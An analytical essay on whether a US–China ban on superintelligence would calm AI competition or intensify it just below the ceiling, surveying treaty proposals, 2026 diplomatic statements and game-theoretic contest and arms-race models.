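# Would a ban on superintelligence calm US–China AI competition or concentrate it just below the line?

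## What would a ceiling on AI forbid?

A capability ceiling is an agreed limit on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may be able to do that leaves development below it legal. Most proposals for one concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, so a ceiling would have little effect unless both governments accepted it. As of early December 2026, no agreement between them limits how capable AI may become.

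People who want a ceiling usually argue that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. A ceiling would also change the rivalry between the US and China, but it is hard to tell in which direction. A state that had superintelligence before anyone else might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. If both countries kept to a ban, neither could gain that advantage through superintelligence, but they could still build any AI below the ceiling, including systems for hacking, weapons design and factory work, and keep improving it until the next improvement would break the agreement.

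One prediction is that the race would calm down. Coming second in a race for a decisive strategic advantage could mean losing everything, which gives each side a reason to hurry and skimp on safety. If a ban removed that danger, a government could survive coming second, and so could wait for test results. Another prediction is that the race would instead concentrate just below the ceiling. Money and talent that would have gone into crossing it would go into the most capable systems still permitted. Small leads there might still matter a great deal, and each side would know that the other was one step from a forbidden system.

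Officials already talk about AI as a contest. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. A ceiling would have to work on governments with both motives, and its effect would depend a good deal on where the line was drawn. Proposals for a "ban" draw it in very different places.

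### Superintelligence and the step before it

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Compute is the processing power they use to train models and, afterwards, to run them. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute generally makes a model more capable, but so do better algorithms and data, so two runs of the same size, a year apart, can produce models of quite different ability.

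People have done most of the work of finding those better algorithms. In automated AI research, AI systems design, test and train better AI systems with little or no human labour. This could start recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this process could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence that allowed fully automated research would leave both countries very close to what they had banned. Some proposals therefore draw the line at automated research rather than at superintelligence itself.

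That choice has its own difficulty, because the automation is already under way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. A treaty could forbid superintelligence in advance, but negotiators would have to decide how much automated research is too much while laboratories were already doing some.

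### Four ways to write a limit

Negotiators could aim a limit at capabilities, inputs, activities or speed, and each choice leaves rivals something different to compete over.

A limit on capabilities directly targets what people fear, but somebody has to measure the capability, and a test on a finished model comes after the forbidden system already exists. Limits on inputs avoid this by capping things that inspectors can count beforehand, such as chips or training compute, but they work only as well as the count predicts what a model will be able to do. A limit on activities forbids a kind of work, such as research into new training methods, so inspectors need to know what people in laboratories are working on. Limits on speed, such as waiting periods before new models may do AI research, don't cap capability, so a developer who keeps to the permitted pace may eventually reach any level,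 including superintelligence.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, proposes a pure capability limit. Its signatories, who number in the tens of thousands according to Scher and colleagues, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that development can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Statement includes no numerical threshold, test or inspection scheme, and its brevity probably helped to attract so many signatories.

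Read literally, the definition would allow a system that outperformed every human at finding software flaws and designing weapons but remained mediocre at a fair number of other things, because it would not outperform all humans on essentially all tasks. It would also allow a research programme that automated most of AI development, provided the resulting systems did not meet the definition. Of the proposals discussed here, this one comes closest to banning only the last step. Both predictions apply most directly to it because it removes the prize while nearly everything else remains legal.

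### A much lower ceiling

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to show what the prohibition could look like in practice, and it forbids far more than superintelligence. It starts by limiting training compute. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit called the Strict Threshold. A developer would need approval from the coalition of member states for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the coalition would monitor those runs. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP.

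These thresholds are low. By the paper's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, four to five times the proposed limit. The paper classes both 2025 models as near the frontier. It favors erring on the low side because nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities, and setting the threshold too high would do enormous harm. The parties could change the thresholds during the negotiations or afterwards.

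A second input limit supports the first by barring anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its peak rate in low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes necessary, and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone trying to reach 10²⁴ much faster in secret would have to hide and link many such clusters.

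Compute limits alone would not stop AI capabilities from improving, because better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can get from a fixed amount of compute. According to the paper, models trained at the Strict Threshold will probably be more capable, potentially much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. The draft agreement would therefore also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers would help to enforce this. The paper describes the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but they would cover certain machine-learning research and might expand later, which could lead to long arguments over what research they prohibit.

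The agreement would mainly permit the use of existing AI. Members of the coalition would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check whether owners were running existing models or training new ones. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the monitoring. The United States and China would be the initial members of an Executive Council in charge of the agreement, and each would keep its own means of checking on the other. The coalition could use export controls and sanctions against states that did not join, and would disrupt their AI projects if necessary.

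This is close to a freeze. The proposal's stated aim is to halt progress before anyone creates systems able to automate AI research, which puts its line well short of superintelligence. Under such a treaty, the two powers could hardly race to build systems just short of the forbidden one, because the treaty would allow little beyond what both already had. They would compete over who made better use of existing models in armies, factories and laboratories. For readers who take seriously the prediction that a ban would concentrate competition just below the line, this may be an argument for a low ceiling. The proposal acknowledges that the world would forgo all the benefits of more capable models and that the United States would lose its technological lead.

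In 2025 they judged that the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it at once, but that later advances could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. They also doubted that partial measures would work for long. They thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries made a deal without worldwide enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

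### A ceiling that rises, and a limit on pace

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the line in yet another place. It is a scenario, not a treaty text, in which a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040 while AI below that level keeps improving.

The deal begins with a freeze in which each country declares its data centres and stops all new training, though existing models continue to run. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, which requires every frontier company to publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. Companies do not have to publish the weights, and the plan advises against it, because a covert project could use them to move quickly past the line. If one government objects to something the other is working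 on, the two discuss it and may agree to ban it. In any given year, the plan therefore forbids whatever the parties have not yet agreed to allow. The ceiling rises as researchers make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them.

The authors have some sympathy for a complete pause, but they think even a well-run one would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and restart the race, perhaps at a worse moment. They also think a longer pause gives a hidden project more chance of reaching superintelligence first. Their plan lets both countries build new data centres under the deal. This adds to the overhang, the stock of chips, methods and data built up legally below the line that would speed a later crossing. To contain that danger, they propose that each country put its new data centres where its rival could most easily seize them,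 with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own machines to keep the other from taking them.

Plan A assumes that the American government acts in the best interests of itself and the world. Only China behaves in the scenario as its authors think it would in reality, so the scenario should not be read as a forecast. It is still useful as an account of what a ceiling might permit, because it falls between the Statement, which leaves the field open, and the near-freeze of Scher and colleagues. Under Plan A, rivals could keep competing, but they would be able to see each other's methods in full.

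Amodei's September essay, sometimes mentioned together with these proposals, differs from them in seeking to limit the pace of progress. Staff at AI companies had already used this idea in the title of their July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei writes that pacing means companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so, and does not mean halting training or technical progress. He sets out three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible",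 while taking verification seriously.

None of those steps would forbid building superintelligence. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead, so the race would continue more slowly with the United States still ahead. He writes that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", which leaves room for a ceiling, but he does not propose one.

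### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2026 the Trump administration began calling AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. The phrase in White House documents therefore covers chatbots and image generators as well as AI that outperforms all humans, so a "super intelligence" agreement may have nothing to do with the latter.

One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for Axios as "Press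 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord calls for care with powerful models but does not limit how powerful they may be.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They formally established it during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two texts are otherwise nearly the same. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, though the American version says the next exchange is due by November and the Chinese version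 says in November. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese list of eight outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses the term "AI" throughout and contains no limit on AI of any kind.

The incident channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear in September what sort of incident would justify using the channel. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

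It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of its first meeting, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry referred him to the responsible department, as the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), states that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. It mentions no session of the dialogue, and there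 appears to be no public report of one by early December.

According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. This is weak evidence of a new commitment, because the Chinese account does not use the phrase and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), from the same day, suggests otherwise. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

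Bessent gave the most concrete account of what the leaders settled. Back from Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to make it as capable as they can. Bessent seemed to regard that as a merit, saying the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

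The United States already imposes a one-sided limit on inputs by restricting the advanced chips that Chinese buyers may obtain. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten those restrictions, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. Such restrictions are meant to keep one competitor behind the other, whereas a ceiling would hold both below the same line. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and neither government has announced a proposal for a ceiling.

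## Why might removing the final prize calm the race?

How badly a government needs to win a technology race depends on what happens to the loser. A country whose rival builds a better fighter jet can usually build its own a few years later, but it might never catch up with a rival that used superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A ban on superintelligence could calm the race by removing that risk, so both governments could spend less and test more.

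This argument depends on the prize, meaning how much better it is to win than to lose, and on decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in effort or capability raises the chance of winning. A ban on superintelligence would presumably shrink the prize, but the remaining contest would not necessarily be less decisive.

### A contest between equals

Economists usually study such rivalries with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Two equal states spend x and y on the race. The first wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), and each values winning over losing at V. The exponent r, the contest's decisiveness, determines how strongly spending affects the odds. When r is 0, spending has no effect and each state wins half the time. A state that spends twice as much as its rival wins 67% of the time when r is 1 and 80% of the time when r is 2.

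Each state keeps adding money as long as another unit brings in more than it costs. When both spend the same amount x, one more unit raises a state's chance of winning by r/(4x), so that unit is worth rV/(4x). Setting this equal to its cost of 1 gives x = rV/4. Neither state can then do better by changing only its own spending, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives a formula for any number of equal contestants and proves that spending rises with the prize in a much wider family of contests. The two-state formula holds for r up to 2. For larger r, *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that there is no equilibrium in which each side settles on a definite amount.

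Suppose superintelligence makes the prize, V, worth 100, and the contest's decisiveness, r, is 1. Each state then spends 25. If a ban cuts the prize to 40 and leaves r alone, each spends 10, as supporters of a ban hope. But if the ban cuts the prize only to 60, and the contest below the line is twice as decisive, each spends 30. Together they spend 60, as much as the prize is worth, so on average each does no better than if it had conceded. Spending depends only on r times V, so a ban calms this contest only if it shrinks the prize by a larger factor than it raises decisiveness. A ban that doubled decisiveness, for example, would have to cut the prize by more than half.

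Nobody has measured r or V for AI, but researchers have tested the model on people competing for money in laboratories. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that effort rises with the prize and falls when luck matters more, as the theory predicts. However, across 30 experiments with r equal to 1, participants put in 72% more effort on average than the equilibrium predicts. With the same excess, the two states above would spend 43 each before the ban and 17 after it, so the ban would still calm them, though they would spend more than predicted both before and after.

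One explanation for the overspending is that people enjoy winning. When Sheremeta had participants compete for no prize, some still made an effort just to win, and the same people competed harder when money was at stake. Governments care about prestige too, and a ban on superintelligence would not remove the prestige of leading in whatever remained. If each state valued winning for its own sake at 20, the ban would cut spending by half, from 30 to 15, instead of by 60%, from 25 to 10. Groups competing with other groups overspend even more, and their contests are closer to a race between countries, though none of these participants was deciding on national security.

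### Trading safety for speed

The states in Tullock's model can waste money but cannot be reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which they can, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

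Enmity drives the race in this model, as the prize drives the contest in Tullock's. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be careful, but the laggard can overtake it by being careless. To deter the laggard, the leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking it would take more risk than winning is worth. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader reaches this point when its safety equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity.

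With a lead of 0.1 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Halving enmity lowers that chance only to 80%. Enmity has to fall to 0.2 before the chance is 50%, and to 0.1 before the leader takes no risks. These percentages come from a very simple model and are not forecasts about real AI. But they suggest that when rivals are close and the winner takes everything, a ban would have to remove most of the prize, because making it somewhat smaller barely reduces the risk.

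*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Two states still choose between safety and performance, but the better performer is now only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a decisiveness parameter, m. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

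At low decisiveness, states take hardly any risks because they gain little by cutting corners. The chance of disaster generally rises with decisiveness, and in a highly decisive race it can approach its maximum even when enmity is low. Emery-Xu and colleagues use "enmity" to cover both how bitter the rivalry is and how much power the technology would bring. They point out that states seldom cut many corners on a new fighter jet or tank, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race does them little harm. A ban on superintelligence would reduce the power at stake but not the bitterness of the rivalry.

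A ceiling might also raise decisiveness. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, decisiveness tends to be low when researchers are searching for an idea that works and high when they are iterating on an existing technology. A ceiling would push both countries towards refining systems they already understand, where extra money more reliably buys a better model. But if recursive self-improvement works as its believers expect, a small lead in the race to superintelligence would grow by itself, making that race about as decisive as possible. The argument that a ban would calm competition depends on which contest is more decisive, and theory alone cannot settle that.

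Both papers also examine what happens when rivals learn how capable the other is, which matters because a ceiling would need inspections. In the first model, capabilities run from 0 to 1. With e at 1, the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it knows nothing about its only rival's capability. It raises that level to 0.8 if it learns that the rival is far behind, at 0.2, but lowers it to 0.1 if it learns that the rival is close, at 0.9.

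Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness makes the race more dangerous when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. In a less decisive race, even a state that finds its rival close behind gains little by cutting corners on safety.

The United States and China seem to be close. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) cites some estimates that leading Chinese models trail American ones by only three to six months. Inspectors enforcing a ceiling would keep confirming to both governments that the gap is small. If the contest below the line were highly decisive, the inspections that made the ban believable could also make both sides more careless with everything it permitted. Plan A, under which frontier companies would publish their algorithms, runs this risk, though sharing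 methods should also make a small lead harder to turn into a victory.

A ceiling would probably make accidents less severe as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take more risks when a disaster would harm them less. They use this result to compare democracies with autocracies, but it applies just as well to a ban. A government that would never take risks with a superintelligence might take them with a hacking system whose failure it expected to survive. The world could then have more accidents and still be safer, as long as each did much less harm.

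### What each government thinks it can win

The models assume that both states want the prize. Most writing about Chinese aims concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, so a government could pursue AGI without wanting what a ban would forbid.

In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the China researcher Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were more focused on other races, namely to make models more efficient, widen adoption, and build AI into the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same case. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI throughout the domestic economy, in forms they can monitor and steer.

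Beijing wants influence abroad too. Tan's *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026) reports that Xi promised in July 2026 to help other countries develop AI and to promote Chinese open-source models. China has also set up an international AI body, WAICO, whose 29 founding members all come from the Global South. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats WAICO as part of a Chinese bid to write the rules for AI. China could still pursue all these goals under a ban on superintelligence.

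Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further and argues that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence. It says China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy, accepting models one or two years behind America's and trying to win by putting them into factories, drones and weapons sooner. If China's leaders expected superintelligence, the argument goes, the delay would worry them more. But the blog bases much of this on private conversations, and practical limits could also explain China's behaviour. Chan lists limited access to compute and capital among the reasons for China's approach, and a government that cannot win one race has good reason to enter others. If the newer estimates of the gap are right, China has also followed much faster than the strategy required.

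However, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that China is pursuing both adoption and AGI. The state builds computing centres and funds research, and expects companies to turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba is one of those companies, and its chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Even the work on physical integration may be aimed at AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a trial in Wuhan in which AI agents learn by interacting with natural environments, an approach that Beijing scientists proposed in 2021. It also describes plans to extend the approach nationwide.

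The signs have become stronger this autumn. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which seems a fair reading. There is less evidence about the leadership, and little of it suggests that Beijing sees superintelligence as the one prize that would settle its rivalry with Washington.

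Washington's aims are hardly clearer. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that American companies were the ones racing. The Trump administration then seemed more sceptical of AGI and superintelligence than its predecessor and more focused on keeping American technology dominant worldwide, but it still spoke of a race that one side must lose. Outside government, prominent think tanks were calling for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Since then the White House has started calling all AI "super intelligence", which makes its statements harder to interpret. In November 2026 Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and he does not sound determined to reach it first.

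American officials and executives say they fear a Chinese lead in AI generally. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei agreeing with Bessent that such a lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Amodei's example is that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. Building these drones doesn't require superintelligence, so a ban would leave this fear largely intact. Bauschard complains that those who warn of a Chinese lead rarely specify which capability they mean, how large the lead would be or how long it would last. Those details would make it easier to tell how much of the prize a ban would remove.

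The two governments may therefore value the forbidden prize very differently, which changes what a ban does. Corchón gives formulas for contestants who want different things. Suppose that r is 1 and that winning is worth 100 to Washington, which believes in superintelligence, but only 40 to Beijing, which wants factories and export markets. The United States then spends about 20 and China about 8. If a ban lowers the value of winning to 40 for Washington too, each spends 10. American spending halves, but Chinese spending rises because the United States is no longer willing to outspend China so heavily. America's chance of winning falls from 71% to 50%. The race is calmer overall in this example, but Washington would have an obvious reason to refuse the ban.

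### Companies, and whether anyone would believe the ban

Every model so far treats each country as a single player, but American companies compete with one another at least as directly as with China. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and a ban on superintelligence would leave them most of what they compete for. A ban might therefore calm the two governments while their companies kept racing. More competitors can also mean more danger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with capabilities from 0 to 1, e at 1 and everything public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

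The interests of companies and governments differ in other ways. Astral Codex Ten points to Nvidia, which has lobbied for permission to sell advanced chips to China. It cites an estimate that such sales could have cut America's compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. Green European Journal argues that Silicon Valley has used the threat of China catching up to resist regulation at home. Companies that benefit from talk of a race would have little reason to stop talking about it once a ban was in place.

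Each government would also have to believe that the other was keeping to the ban. The campaign group Pause AI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argues that China should want a treaty if it guarantees that other nations will stop and can be enforced well enough. That condition is hard to meet, and doubt about the ban restores much of the original prize. Suppose the prize is 40 if the ban holds and 100 if it fails, and each government thinks the two equally likely. The expected prize is then 70, and with r at 1, each spends 17.5 instead of 10. This assumes that the money would help whether or not the ban held, as spending on chips and researchers generally would. If the contest below the line were also more decisive, with r at 1.5 there but still at 1 if the ban failed, each would spend 20, only a fifth less than the 25 it would spend with no ban.

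Past arms races give some reason to expect such doubts to last. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was apparent that Germany would lose. They also describe the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s, when Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4 intercontinental missiles to their own 40. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000.

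## When does a cap make rivals compete harder?

No treaty limited the American missile build-up of the early 1960s. A cap would have given both sides a limit to stop at, but it would not have removed their reasons for building. Rivals who still want to get ahead when they reach a cap may compete harder over whatever it doesn't restrict. Economists and political scientists have identified some of the conditions under which this happens, though mostly for lobbying and weapons rather than AI.

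### Pressure at the cap

One of the first mathematical models of an arms race came from the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson in 1919. As Fearon (2011) explains in *Arming and Arms Races*, Richardson's states build at a rate that depends on how threatened they feel and how much their people resist the expense. If x and y are the two states' stocks of arms, the first state's stock changes at the rate

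dx/dt = ky − ax + g

and the second state follows the same rule with x and y exchanged. Here k is how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, and a is how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The last term, g, is a standing grievance or ambition that would lead it to arm even against an unarmed rival.

Suppose a treaty caps each state's arms at c. Once both reach the cap, each would still like to build at the rate (k − a)c + g. With k = 0.5, a = 0.4, g = 1 and c = 10, that rate is 2, twice what it was when neither had any arms. If the burden of arms weighs on them more heavily, with a = 0.8, their arms level off near 3.3 and never reach the cap.

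In the first case, the pressure rises with the height of the cap, from 1.5 at a cap of 5 to 3 at a cap of 20, because each state reacts more strongly to its rival's arms than to the burden of its own. A high, late cap must therefore hold back more pressure than a low, early one. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence expect it to make each side less afraid of the other, which would lower k. If k fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the pressure at a cap of 10 would be zero.

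Fearon objects that the states in Richardson's model react automatically. They cannot choose to cheat, attack, or spend their money on something else, so the equations show how much pressure is left over but not what it leads to.

In Fearon's model, states choose in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. Both states build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none. They stop at the first whole number of units above 1/(m − 1). When m is 1.5, they stop at 3 units each, because 4 units against 3 is a ratio of about 1.33, which is too low to win.

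Fearon does not include a treaty, but suppose one limited both states to two units each. Either could then win by building a third before the other responded. A cap can hold rivals at a more dangerous level than they would have reached without it, unless inspectors catch the extra unit in time. This result holds only if an extra unit matters less as stocks grow, which is probably true of missiles but may not be true of AI.

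### A limit that levels the contest

Most later work on caps responds to Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), which studies whether limits on campaign contributions reduce spending. In its model, two lobbyists spend money to win the same political prize. The higher spender wins, and the loser gets nothing back. Economists call this an all-pay auction, and Che and Gale consider it a suitable model for research and development contests too. It is as decisive as a contest can be because the slightest lead in spending wins outright, whereas spending more in Tullock's contest only improves the odds.

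Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger side and 60 to the weaker side. Che and Gale's formulas then give these average results:

| Cap on each side | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends | Total | Stronger side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 18 | 48 | 70% |
| 40 | 30 | 18 | 48 | 70% |
| 29 | 29 | 29 | 58 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

Without a cap, the stronger side can always outspend the weaker one, which would never spend more than 60. The weaker side stays out 40% of the time, so the stronger side spends less than it would otherwise have to. Neither can settle on a fixed amount, because its rival would then either slightly outspend it or spend nothing, so both vary their spending unpredictably.

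A cap of 29 draws the weaker side in because the stronger side can no longer outspend it. If both spend 29, each wins half the time. An even chance of winning 60 is worth 30 to the weaker side, so it expects to gain 1 after costs. Either side would certainly lose if it spent less than the other's 29, so both spend the full 29 every time.

Only caps between 24 and 30 have this effect in the example. Above 30, the weaker side cannot afford to match the cap every time, and average spending stays at 48. Below 24, both sides spend up to the cap, but the total falls below 48. Che and Gale suggest that a limit on research spending could likewise raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner.

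A cap does not raise total spending when both sides value the prize equally. If it is worth 60 to each, they spend 60 in total without a cap, and a cap of 29 each lowers this to 58. The increase is small when the valuations are close. A cap can raise total spending by at most about 5% when they are 100 and 90, compared with 25% when they are 100 and 60.

A ban can also level the contest by changing what winning is worth to each side. In the earlier case, superintelligence makes winning worth 100 to Washington but only 40 to Beijing, and a ban lowers it to 40 for both. In Tullock's contest, that ban reduced total spending by about 30%. In an all-pay auction, the two spend 20 and 8 on average before the ban and 20 each after it, a rise of more than 40%. Washington spends as much as before for a smaller prize because Beijing no longer stays out most of the time. So the same ban could calm the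 competition if luck helps decide the winner, but intensify it if the slightest lead is enough to win.

### Caps that rivals can get round

In Che and Gale's model, nobody can exceed the cap. *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* (Kaplan and Wettstein, 2006) considers caps that a contestant can exceed by accepting a disadvantage, such as a fine, a risk of punishment, or a less efficient way of competing. One of its examples is American college sport, where strict rules limit how universities may recruit athletes. The University of Oregon kept to those rules while spending $3 million on a football locker room.

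Kaplan and Wettstein find that a cap does not change total spending if both sides face the same costs of getting round it. In the example above, spending would stay at 48, and the stronger side would still win 70% of the time. Each side in effect decides how much it is willing to lose, and part of that now goes on fines or inefficient methods, so the bids fall. An AI ceiling that rivals could get round in the same way might reduce the capabilities they displayed without reducing what they spent on the rivalry.

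Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* (2006), answered that a cap makes the contest more even, which makes both sides try harder. A leaky cap may do this when the two sides' costs differ, but not when their costs are identical, because then the stronger side can still outspend the weaker one. Suppose the prize is worth 60 to both sides, but one side can match any bid at half the other's cost. They spend 30 in total. If a cap raises the lower-cost side's costs to three-quarters of its rival's, they spend 45.

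Whether a cap makes rivals compete harder depends on which side it hurts more. In one case in the reply, each side competes with both money and effort, and the stronger side relies more on money. A cap on money can then raise the stronger side's costs without changing the weaker side's, so total costs rise and the weaker side usually wins more often. A limit on training compute might work this way if American companies relied more on large numbers of chips and Chinese companies more on efficient methods.

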